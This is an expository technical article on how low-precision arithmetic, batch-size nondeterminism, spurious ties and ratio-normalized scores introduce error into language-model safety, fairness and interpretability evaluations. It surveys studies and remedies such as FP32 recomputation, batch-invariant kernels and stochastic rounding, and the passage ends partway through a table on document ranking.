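# Low-precision arithmetic and ratio-normalized scores as sources of error in AI safety evaluations

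## Rounding, ties, flips and ratio scores: the basic ideas

Numerical error is the difference between a computer's result and the result of exact arithmetic. Every measurement of a language model contains some, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds away the rest. The error is usually far too small to affect a conclusion. It becomes a concern in AI safety evaluations, which test for behavior such as refusing dangerous requests, and in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. Researchers in both areas often run models in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps three or four decimal digits, and many of their metrics depend on a small difference between two scores or on the ratio of two such differences.

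### From logits to a score

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, it computes a raw score called a logit. A function named softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Under greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. The margin, which is the highest logit minus the second-highest, measures how close the choice was.

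Many benchmarks score the finished text. A program compares the final answer with an answer key, or a second model labels the response as a refusal or as compliance, and the benchmark reports the share of responses in each class. Other benchmarks use the model's logits directly, without generating a response. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, used this method to study fairness audits. They gave a model a person's record and a question with two possible label words, then subtracted one word's logit from the other's. They converted the difference to a score between 0 and 1 and counted the answer as positive if the score reached a fixed threshold. Interpretability researchers often use the logit difference itself as the measurement.

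Any rounding error, however small, changes a continuous metric. It changes a yes-or-no decision only if it moves the score across the threshold, in which case the decision flips.

### Number formats and spacing

A floating-point number is stored in a binary version of scientific notation. Its exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and its fraction bits set how many significant digits it has.

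| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Step between neighbors from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.0156 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 8 | 0.0000019 |
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 16 | 0.0000000000000036 |

BF16 came from the Google Brain research group. Higham (2020) explains in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* that its designers judged neural networks to be much more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the number of fraction digits. So they kept the exponent size of FP32 and gave up most of the fraction. FP16 has a narrower range than BF16 but finer resolution.

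The last column of the table depends on the size of the number, because larger representable values are farther apart. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) state that neighboring BF16 values from 2^e up to 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart. The spacing is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, 2^(4−7) or 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 8 between 1024 and 2048.

Near 20, the available BF16 values are 20, 20.125, 20.25, 20.375 and so on. Suppose two tokens have exact logits of 20.28 and 20.31. Both are below 20.3125, the midpoint between 20.25 and 20.375, so they round down to 20.25 and the second token's lead of 0.03 disappears. Logits of 20.30 and 20.32 fall on opposite sides of that midpoint and round to 20.25 and 20.375, so this smaller gap of 0.02 grows to 0.125, about six times its true size.

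Rounding two numbers to the same format can make them equal but cannot reverse their order, so a reversal must come from another error earlier in the computation. Later steps cannot restore a difference lost to rounding. In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues, the logits 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1025 from both logits should leave the probabilities unchanged, but in BF16, −1025 and −1024 both round to −1024, so both probabilities become 0.5. Converting the rounded logits to FP32 afterwards only copies the equal values into a longer format.

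Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the error in a real model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and compared the logits for the first token of each answer with those from an FP32 reference. The largest discrepancy across the vocabulary averaged about 0.03 in two FP16 configurations and about 0.26 in three BF16 ones. This roughly eightfold difference is expected because FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16. But rounding a finished logit near 20 to BF16 can move it by at most half a step, 0.0625, so much of the 0.26 must have built up inside the network.

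### Order of addition and cancellation

Error can build up in long sums. Each logit is a sum of thousands of products, and so are most of the quantities in the layers before it. In floating-point arithmetic, the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the terms affects the result, unlike in exact arithmetic.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show how the order of addition can change a BF16 sum. The first BF16 value above 1 is 1.0078, so anything between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. BF16 addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In FP32 both orders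 give the same result for these three numbers, although order can still change other sums in much later digits.

Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among many small cores and then combine the partial results. How they divide the work can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch, but none of this has to be random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one BF16 matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same bits every time. The result for an input did change with the size of its batch, because most matrix-multiplication libraries lack batch invariance, the property that an input gives bit-identical results whatever else the machine processes with it. Wu and Xu likewise found that each of their nine configurations reproduced its own logits exactly on a second run, but that the configurations disagreed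 with one another. Repeating a run under identical conditions therefore cannot show how large the rounding error is.

Subtracting two nearly equal rounded numbers cancels their leading digits, and what remains may be mostly rounding error. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) gives the standard example. With three decimal digits, 3.34² rounds from 11.1556 to 11.2, and 4 × 1.22 × 2.28 rounds from 11.1264 to 11.1. Each rounded value is within half a percent of the truth, but their difference is 0.1, more than three times the exact difference of 0.0292. The subtraction itself was exact and, as Goldberg puts it, only exposed the error of the earlier multiplications. The same problem affected the logits 20.30 and 20.32 above, and it can affect any metric that subtracts one logit from another.

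### Ties and flips

A tie is two options with equal computed scores in a single run. If the exact scores differ, as 20.28 and 20.31 do, the tie is spurious. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025), a paper on systems that rank documents, warns that an evaluation that ignores such ties may give unpredictable results, because something other than the scores then determines which document comes first. Ties also distort the statistics of margins. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates how densely margins cluster near zero. The BF16 data contained a cluster of exact ties but no margins between zero and the first step of the number grid, and the estimated density came out negative in 50 of 54 cases. The researchers switched to computing the final layer in FP32.

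A flip is a change of token, label or verdict for the same input between two runs. Ties and flips can occur separately. If the software always resolves a tie in favor of the first option in the list, every run will give the same answer, which may be wrong if the tie is spurious. A flip can occur without a tie when one run computes 20.25 and 20.375 for two tokens and another computes 20.375 and 20.25.

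Whether a flip can happen depends on both the margin and the error. In the worst case, the leading token's logit falls by the full error while its rival's rises by the same amount. Wu and Xu prove that the greedy token cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. Their measurements are consistent with this. The median margin on their 500 prompts was 2.31, and only 39 prompts had a margin below 0.25. In the FP16 and BF16 configurations described above, the greedy token changed only on those 39 prompts, from 7.7% of them in FP16 to 23.1% in one BF16 setup.

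However, the 0.25 cutoff also depends on how attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, is implemented. With an unfused implementation, the BF16 errors were about eight times larger, and 2.7% of the prompts with margins of 1 or more also changed.

Likewise, when a score is compared with a threshold, the decision can flip only if the error is at least as large as the distance between the two. Such cases may be rare. Zhang and Chu compared FP64 with strict FP32 on a model with 4 billion parameters and found no change in 204,204 decisions. TF32, a GPU mode that rounds the inputs of each matrix multiplication to 10 fraction bits, changed about 40 decisions.

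### Ratio-normalized scores

Raw differences are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often rescale them:

score = (observed − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

In a typical interpretability experiment, the reference is the full model's result, the baseline is the result after the researcher removes the relevant information, and the observed value is the result of running only the components under study. The score is 0 if those components recover none of the effect and 1 if they recover all of it.

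A small error changes a ratio score more when the divisor is small. Suppose the exact observed value is 20.07, which BF16 rounds to 20.125, an error of 0.055. The baselines and references below are exact BF16 values, so they add no error.

| Baseline | Reference | Divisor | Score from 20.07 | Score from 20.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 8 | 0.509 | 0.516 |
| 20 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

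In both rows, the error changes the score by 0.055 divided by the divisor. With a divisor of 8, that is only about 0.007, but with a divisor of 0.25 it is enough to change the result from "about a quarter of the effect" to "half of the effect".

The divisor is itself a difference, so it is also subject to cancellation. A baseline of 20.02 and a reference of 20.05 both round to 20, which makes the divisor zero. With 20.05 and 20.07, the rounded divisor is 0.125 instead of 0.02, and the score shrinks to about a sixth of its correct value, even if the numerator is right. An error larger than the true divisor can also reverse the divisor's sign and turn a positive share into a negative one. A small divisor magnifies the error from testing too few prompts in the same way as it magnifies rounding error.

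The impact ratio in Zhang and Chu's audits is less exposed to these errors because it involves no subtraction. It divides the lowest selection rate of any group by the highest, and a ratio below four-fifths counts as evidence of adverse impact. None of the numerical configurations they tried, down to 8-bit formats, changed a verdict under that rule.

### Noise, bias and confounds

Errors whose direction varies from input to input behave like noise and largely cancel when averaged over many inputs. Errors that mostly point the same way are a bias, and using a larger test set only gives a more precise measurement of that bias. Repeating the same input in the same configuration may produce the same error each time, in which case repetition will not average it away.

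Errors from rounding to the nearest value are often close to noise. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) derives that their mean is zero if the exact values are spread evenly across the gaps between representable numbers, whatever the width of the gap. This result does not hold for truncation, which discards the extra digits and so always moves a number toward zero. Zhang and Chu observed the effect on an Apple M5 chip, which by default truncates the inputs of matrix products. For a small neural network that predicted employment status, 31 decisions flipped relative to FP64, all in the same direction.

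Noise can also become bias when a metric discards the sign of a difference. If two quantities are truly equal and random noise shifts each one, their average difference is near zero, but their average absolute difference is above zero, and adding test cases will not reduce it.

A numerical effect becomes a confound when it varies with the condition a study compares and nobody reports it. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on one type of GPU before safety training and on another type afterwards. Any change in the refusal rate then combines the effects of the training and the hardware, and a reader who sees only the two rates cannot separate them. Yuan and colleagues raise the same problem in research on new methods, where papers seldom state the hardware configuration and it is hard to tell an improvement from random variation when nobody can reproduce a result exactly.

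Naming the number format is not enough to rule this out. Wu and Xu found that keeping BF16 and changing only the software that ran the model shifted the predicted probabilities slightly more than switching from FP32 to BF16 within one program.

Zhang and Chu's audit of a 24-billion-parameter model gives the clearest example of how such an effect could mislead. The model classified people as employed or not. In strict FP32 it selected 45% of people, and the selection rates of men and women differed by 0.0567, so it failed the audit, which allowed a gap of 0.05. In a serving setup with 8-bit weights and activations, it selected 54%, the gap fell to 0.0417, and it passed. An auditor who compared an old model in the first setup with a new one in the second could have credited the new model with a fairness improvement that came from the serving software. When Zhang and Chu made both setups select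 the same number of people, the 8-bit gap was 0.0541, which was above the limit. The 8-bit setup altered the stored weights as well as the arithmetic, so rounding during computation was only part of the cause. When they changed only the arithmetic, individual decisions near the threshold flipped, but no verdict changed under the tests they had specified in advance.

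## Greedy decoding on reasoning benchmarks: one model, twelve hardware settings

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so many researchers run a benchmark once at temperature zero and treat the score as a fixed property of the model. Yuan and colleagues tested this assumption by changing only the hardware and the batch size.

Two of their four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly. The five benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each model ran on two or four GPUs, either NVIDIA L40S or A100, with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which makes 12 configurations. The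 researchers ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

### How much scores and answer lengths varied

The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations for the two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is in percentage points. For length, the researchers calculated a standard deviation in tokens for each problem and then averaged these across the problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
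|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 4,015 | 2,518 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 | 53 | 15 | 0 |
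| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 124 | 41 | 3 |

On LiveCodeBench, the accuracy of the two reasoning models had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.3 points in BF16 and at most 0.8 in FP32. Accuracy usually varied less in FP16 than in BF16.

The largest standard deviation in accuracy is 9.15 points in BF16, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, against 0 in FP32. The test has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. In the six configurations that used A100s, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, and 13 every time in FP32. The length of its answers varied even more, with a standard deviation of 9,190 tokens, over a quarter of the 32,768 tokens that the reasoning models were allowed. This is a serious difficulty for research that tries to shorten a model's reasoning and measures success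 in tokens.

If the model had an independent 45% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 30), or 9.1 points, close to the measured 9.15. Changing the hardware therefore had about as much effect as sampling a new answer to every problem. For MATH500, where the model solves about 87% of problems, the same formula gives 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.04. The spread is smaller on MATH500 mostly because it has more problems.

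On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 also gave at least two different responses to 99.6% of problems across the 12 configurations, and the texts first differed after 65 tokens on average. In FP32, the responses diverged on 5.8% of problems, after an average of about 1,800 tokens.

The FP32 score is stable, but it may not be a better estimate of the model's ability. Yuan and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per AIME'24 problem at a temperature of 0.7, in six configurations for each format. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 54.4% in FP32, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.9% in BF16, whereas the greedy FP32 score was 43.3%. Greedy decoding and sampling measure somewhat different things, but a greedy run gives only one answer per problem, and that answer may be atypical even when FP32 makes it repeatable. The three sampled averages are nearly equal, which suggests that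 BF16 added noise here but little or no bias.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Batch size can shift the logits slightly by changing the order in which the GPU adds numbers. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU, may split each long sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end.

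Such a shift can change which token the model picks when the top two are close. In one case traced by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit margin in the first configuration was ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, recorded a similar case in Qwen3-8B, where one logit changed by a single step, from 24.625 to 24.5, at the 280th generated token and two tokens swapped ranks.

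The exact condition for a flip is simple. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state it for two runs with no exact ties. The leading token loses its place if and only if, for some rival,

change in the rival's logit − change in the leader's logit > leader's original logit − rival's original logit

An error that moves both logits equally has no effect, however large. Wu and Xu's half-margin rule is the worst case of this condition.

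After the first flip, the texts can keep diverging without any further rounding error. Long answers contain more narrow margins where a flip can occur, which helps explain why the reasoning models varied most.

However, different text often leads to the same final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two larger models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at three levels of server load. With standard software, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points for either model.

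Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and in FP16. It scored 27% and 28% respectively, but solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. The model was weak at the task under their prompt format. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and its usual chat format, accuracy was 66% and only 2% of problems changed between correct and incorrect. A stable average therefore doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable, which matters to an evaluator who needs a verdict on each response, such as whether a model refused a particular request.

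### Batch size or thread order?

Thread scheduling, the order in which a GPU's parallel processes happen to run, can change the order of addition only if several cores add their results to the same number as they finish, an operation called an atomic add. A language model normally needs no atomic adds to generate text. Its kernels either keep each sum on one core or combine partial sums in a fixed order, so the same batch gives the same result. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper as an example of a common but incomplete explanation.

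On this account, the apparent randomness comes from other people's requests. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size changes from moment to moment. Ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, so the batch size affects the rounding in the computation for every request. Even if the server is fully deterministic given all its inputs, a user who controls only their own request can see its output vary.

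Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace, which 992 wrote as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

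All 1,000 completions were identical with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for all batches, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention is harder, because with long texts the software has to split its sums to keep the GPU busy. The kernels therefore fix the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

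In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The deterministic versions therefore took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, though the researchers had made little effort to optimize the kernels.

In the experiment, changing the kernels removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that batch size plays a role. But some standard kernels are nondeterministic even when the batch stays the same. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 GPU with a batch size of 1 and got two or three different token sequences. The flip at the 280th token came from this test. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention kernel, which comes from NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

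Batch invariance would also have removed only part of the variation in the 12-configuration study. With the batch-size setting fixed, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 7.2 to 12.6 points across the four combinations of GPU type and number. Different chips can use different kernels, and dividing a model among more GPUs changes how the partial sums combine. Keeping results the same on different hardware requires either adding numbers in the same order on all of it or reducing the rounding error.

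### Where the error accumulates

Changing the number format can cause flips even when the hardware and batch stay the same. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Repeated runs within each format produced identical text, but the BF16 and FP16 outputs differed for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

They then compared the prompts that diverged with those that did not. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 GSM8K prompts diverged. The internal error after the last layer was similar in both groups, at 1.02 on the researchers' scale for the prompts that diverged and 1.14 for the rest. But the average margin was 0.04 for the prompts that diverged and 5.7 for the rest. In 30 of the 59 cases, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

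This suggested recalculating the output layer (the final step, which produces the logits) in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of tokens. With this repair, exact agreement between the two formats rose from 41% to 63% of prompts on GSM8K and from 30% to 55% on MBPP, a programming benchmark, and generation took less than 4% longer. Recalculating the layer at every token was slower and slightly less effective, with 60% agreement on GSM8K. It also created new divergences by changing tokens at steps where the two runs had agreed. The benefit of the repair disappeared at a batch size of 8.

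Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, studied the layers before the output. They examined the main kernels' machine instructions and found that most of these kernels do their arithmetic in FP32. The error arises when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits for the next one. To check this, they ran a model in FP32 and discarded digits only at these boundaries. The more digits they kept, the fewer answers flipped.

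Each layer adds new error of this kind to the error it receives from earlier layers and from the stored results for earlier tokens. In Qwen3-14B, the total error grew roughly exponentially with depth. Few answers to medical questions flipped when the total error was below a certain threshold, but the share that flipped rose steeply above it. Even 1% of the usual BF16 error, measured as a mean square, exceeded that threshold, so correcting one or two of the worst layers would not be enough.

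The two studies appear to disagree about where the problem lies. Du and colleagues estimate that the output layer causes about 98% of the error in TinyLlama's logits, but they say this figure is rough and depends on simplifying assumptions. Their own experiments indicate that the earlier layers matter too, since doing the whole computation in FP32 produced 88% agreement on GSM8K, while correcting the output layer alone produced 63%. Most plausibly, the margin determines which tokens are vulnerable, and the error from the whole network determines how many of them flip.

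HEAL, the remedy from Zhu and colleagues, therefore works throughout the network. It splits a high-precision number into two FP16 numbers, one for the leading digits and one for the remainder. It then multiplies each on the GPU's fast 16-bit hardware and adds the results. For attention, it stores values as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which wastes fewer bits than a 16-bit floating-point format.

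The researchers tested HEAL on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using five models and three types of GPU, and counted how many answers differed from an FP32 reference. The share that differed was 8% to 17% in BF16, 4% to 6% in FP16, and 0.06% to 0.10% with HEAL. On Qwen3-14B, HEAL took 2.1 to 2.2 times as long per token as BF16.

### When rounding has a direction

The errors described so far push answers in no consistent direction. In *Lost in Rounding*, Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) found errors with a consistent direction in hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer summarizes the text so far in a set of numbers called its state, which it updates and stores after every token. If the software stores the state in BF16, it rounds the same numbers again at each of perhaps 30,000 steps.

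Suppose one of these numbers equals 1 and should shrink by 0.1% at every step. The next BF16 value below 1 is about 0.9961, so 0.999 rounds back to 1 every time. After 1,000 steps the exact value would be about 0.37, but the stored value is still 1. The rounding errors all have the same sign, so they never cancel.

Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing between the two neighboring values at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. The value 0.999 becomes 0.9961 about 26% of the time and 1 about 74% of the time. Each error can be larger than before, but over many steps the number shrinks at the right rate on average.

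Weng and colleagues tested six hybrid reasoning models on 590 competition mathematics problems, changing only the format of the recurrent state. Five of the six produced answers that were 7% to 27% longer with a BF16 state than with an FP32 state. The sixth, Falcon-H1R-7B, showed no effect, and the researchers could not identify why.

The consequences were largest for Qwen3.5-9B. The number of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit rose from 118 to 223, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.8%. A second FP32 run scored 86.6%, so variation between runs is far too small to explain the drop. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with greedy decoding, from 75.6% to 59.8%.

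The BF16 run reached the token limit on all 112 problems that Qwen3.5-9B lost. To test whether the model just needed more tokens, the researchers quadrupled the limit and reran every problem that had reached the old one in either format. That halved the accuracy gap, to 93.6% against 86.6% for BF16. Of the 93 BF16 answers that were still unfinished, 79 were repeating the same text exactly. For another model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, almost all the affected answers finished under the higher limit, and accuracy over the whole set was the same in both formats.

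Stochastic rounding in BF16 removed almost all of the extra answer length in four of the five affected models. Qwen3.5-9B returned to 87.6% accuracy, or 85.6% with a faster random-number generator that made the method as quick as ordinary BF16. The stored numbers had no more digits than before, so the main cause must have been biased rounding rather than the format's low precision. In the fifth model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, accuracy recovered but answers remained about 5% longer than in FP32.

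An evaluator could introduce this bias unknowingly. If a Qwen3.5 model's configuration file does not specify a format for the state, the serving program vLLM 0.33 normally uses BF16, while SGLang 0.5.21, another serving program, uses FP32. An evaluator comparing two models served by different programs could then mistake the effect of the formats for a difference in reasoning ability.

### Comparing the remedies

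The right remedy depends on whether an evaluator needs to reproduce individual answers or estimate an average. The table summarizes the main options, with times relative to ordinary 16-bit processing. The times come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Measured result | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 computation (LayerCast) | Rounding error on any hardware | At most 0.01% of answers flip | 4.4 to 13 times as long per token | Zhu and colleagues |
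| HEAL | Rounding error on any hardware | 0.06% to 0.10% of answers flip | 2.1 to 2.2 times as long per token | Zhu and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant kernels, 2025 | Other requests in the batch | 1,000 identical completions | 1.6 to 2.1 times as long | Thinking Machines |
| Batch-invariant serving, 2026 | Other requests in the batch | Bit-identical output in all tests | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token | Xin and colleagues |
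| Repeated sampling | Noise in an average score | Standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs, 0.4 with 64 | Proportional to the number of runs | Yuan and colleagues |
| Stochastic rounding of the state | Bias in recurrent layers | Extra length largely gone in four of five models | None on Qwen3.5-9B with a fast generator | Weng and colleagues |

Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast to make FP32 more practical. It stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and was about as stable. On AIME'24 it scored 43.3% in all six A100 configurations, the same as FP32. The arithmetic remains slow, however, because a GPU's fastest circuits accept only shorter formats. On Qwen3-14B, Zhu and colleagues measured a time per token 13 times that of BF16 on an H100 and 4.4 times on AMD's MI300X. That may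 be acceptable for a test of 30 problems, but not for a large evaluation.

Batch-invariant kernels make outputs exactly repeatable within one setup. Their early versions slowed every request, including those that did not need to be repeatable. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that had to be repeatable in a group of 11 reduced the whole group's speed by 56%. The paper's method generates text with the ordinary kernels, checks it using a fixed order of addition, and rolls back if a token differs.

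Other methods keep the ordinary kernels and control the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size, so the kernels always divide their sums the same way. Qi and colleagues fix the batch size and the width of each row. This made processing 5% to 7% slower in vLLM, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long. Their guarantee covers only runs with the same batch size, hardware and software.

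The method of Xin and colleagues allows the batch size to vary. It uses fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes the few settings that the serving program would otherwise adjust to the load. Exact repetition on a single system now takes little enough compute for routine evaluations. However, the method does not make results match across different types of GPU, and an answer that is identical on every run may be unrepresentative.

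Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per problem at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. If only one greedy run is possible, they recommend FP32. In their AIME'24 tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, increasing the number of runs from 16 to 64 reduced the standard deviation between configurations from 1.7 to 0.4 points. In FP32 it fell from 1.2 to 0.7, so with 64 runs the number format was no longer the main source of variation.

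Repeated sampling cannot remove a bias such as the one in Qwen3.5-9B. Detecting it requires comparing the results with those from an FP32 state. Weng and colleagues advise reporting accuracy together with the state's format, the average answer length and the share of answers that reach the token limit.

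## Tied scores: when rounding makes different options equal

Spurious ties are most common when scores are large compared with the differences between them, or when a final formula squeezes many different scores into a narrow range.

### A constant added to every logit

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

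In BF16, adding a constant to both logits can change the probabilities. In an example from Chen and colleagues, logits of 0 and 1 both become −1024 when shifted by −1025, so their probabilities change from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.5 each.

Most software subtracts the largest logit before computing the exponentials, to avoid numbers too large to store. Here, rounding had already made the two logits equal before this step removed the offset, so both become 0. The exact logits would have become −1 and 0.

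A large offset can build up during training because it has no effect on the loss in exact arithmetic. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the output layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so the average token vector in that layer does not change. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each coordinate of the update separately, so the average can drift. When Chen and colleagues trained small models at a high learning rate, training eventually broke down in all ten runs with a BF16 output layer but in none of the five with an FP32 one. Subtracting the average vector from every token's vector removes the offset and leaves the exact probabilities unchanged.

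### Logits near 1,000 in Pythia-70M

Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, found a very large offset in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. On about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the model's loss (the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token) rose from 4.55 nats in FP32 to 6.68 in BF16. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 800.

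The median logit was 1061, where BF16 values are 8 apart, and the median gap between the top two logits was only 0.73. If logits fall evenly between BF16 values, two that are 0.73 apart will round to the same value about 91% of the time (1 − 0.73/8), making the two tokens equally likely. In the other 9% of cases, they round to values 8 apart, and the top token becomes about 3,000 times as likely as the second (e^8) when it should be about twice as likely (e^0.73).

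Keeping the weights in BF16 but doing the arithmetic in FP32 brought the loss back to 4.56, so rounding the weights had added almost none of the extra loss. The output layer accounted for 1.7 of the 2.1 extra nats and attention for the other 0.4, so both needed correcting.

Pythia-70M is an extreme case. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* covers 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. At the size of these models' logits, adjacent BF16 values are 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. The top two tokens tied exactly at between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and the text. The median was 1.16%, or about 12 ties in an answer of 1,000 tokens. When compression changed a model only slightly, these ties accounted for most of the flips.

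An evaluator can sometimes detect a BF16 grid without access to the model's weights. Some commercial services return token log probabilities, which differ from the logits by one shared constant. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues searched for a constant that puts 20 of these values back on the grid of a particular format. They inferred that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16 logits, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32.

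### Ties in document ranking

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* measures how much ties can change a benchmark score. A retrieval model scores each document's relevance to a query, and the software sorts the documents by score. Three of the five models in the study end with a softmax or a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the output into a score between 0 and 1.

This last step creates ties. The largest BF16 value below 1 is about 0.996, so every score above about 0.998 rounds to 1. With a sigmoid, every logit above 6.24 produces a score that rounds to 1. Logits of 6.5 and 7 are distinct in BF16, but both give a score of 1. For one query, at least 19 of the 100 documents had the same score, 0.99609375.

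The table shows the average number of different scores among the top documents for one model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, on ten datasets.

| Format | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.22 | 81.3 | 443.8 |
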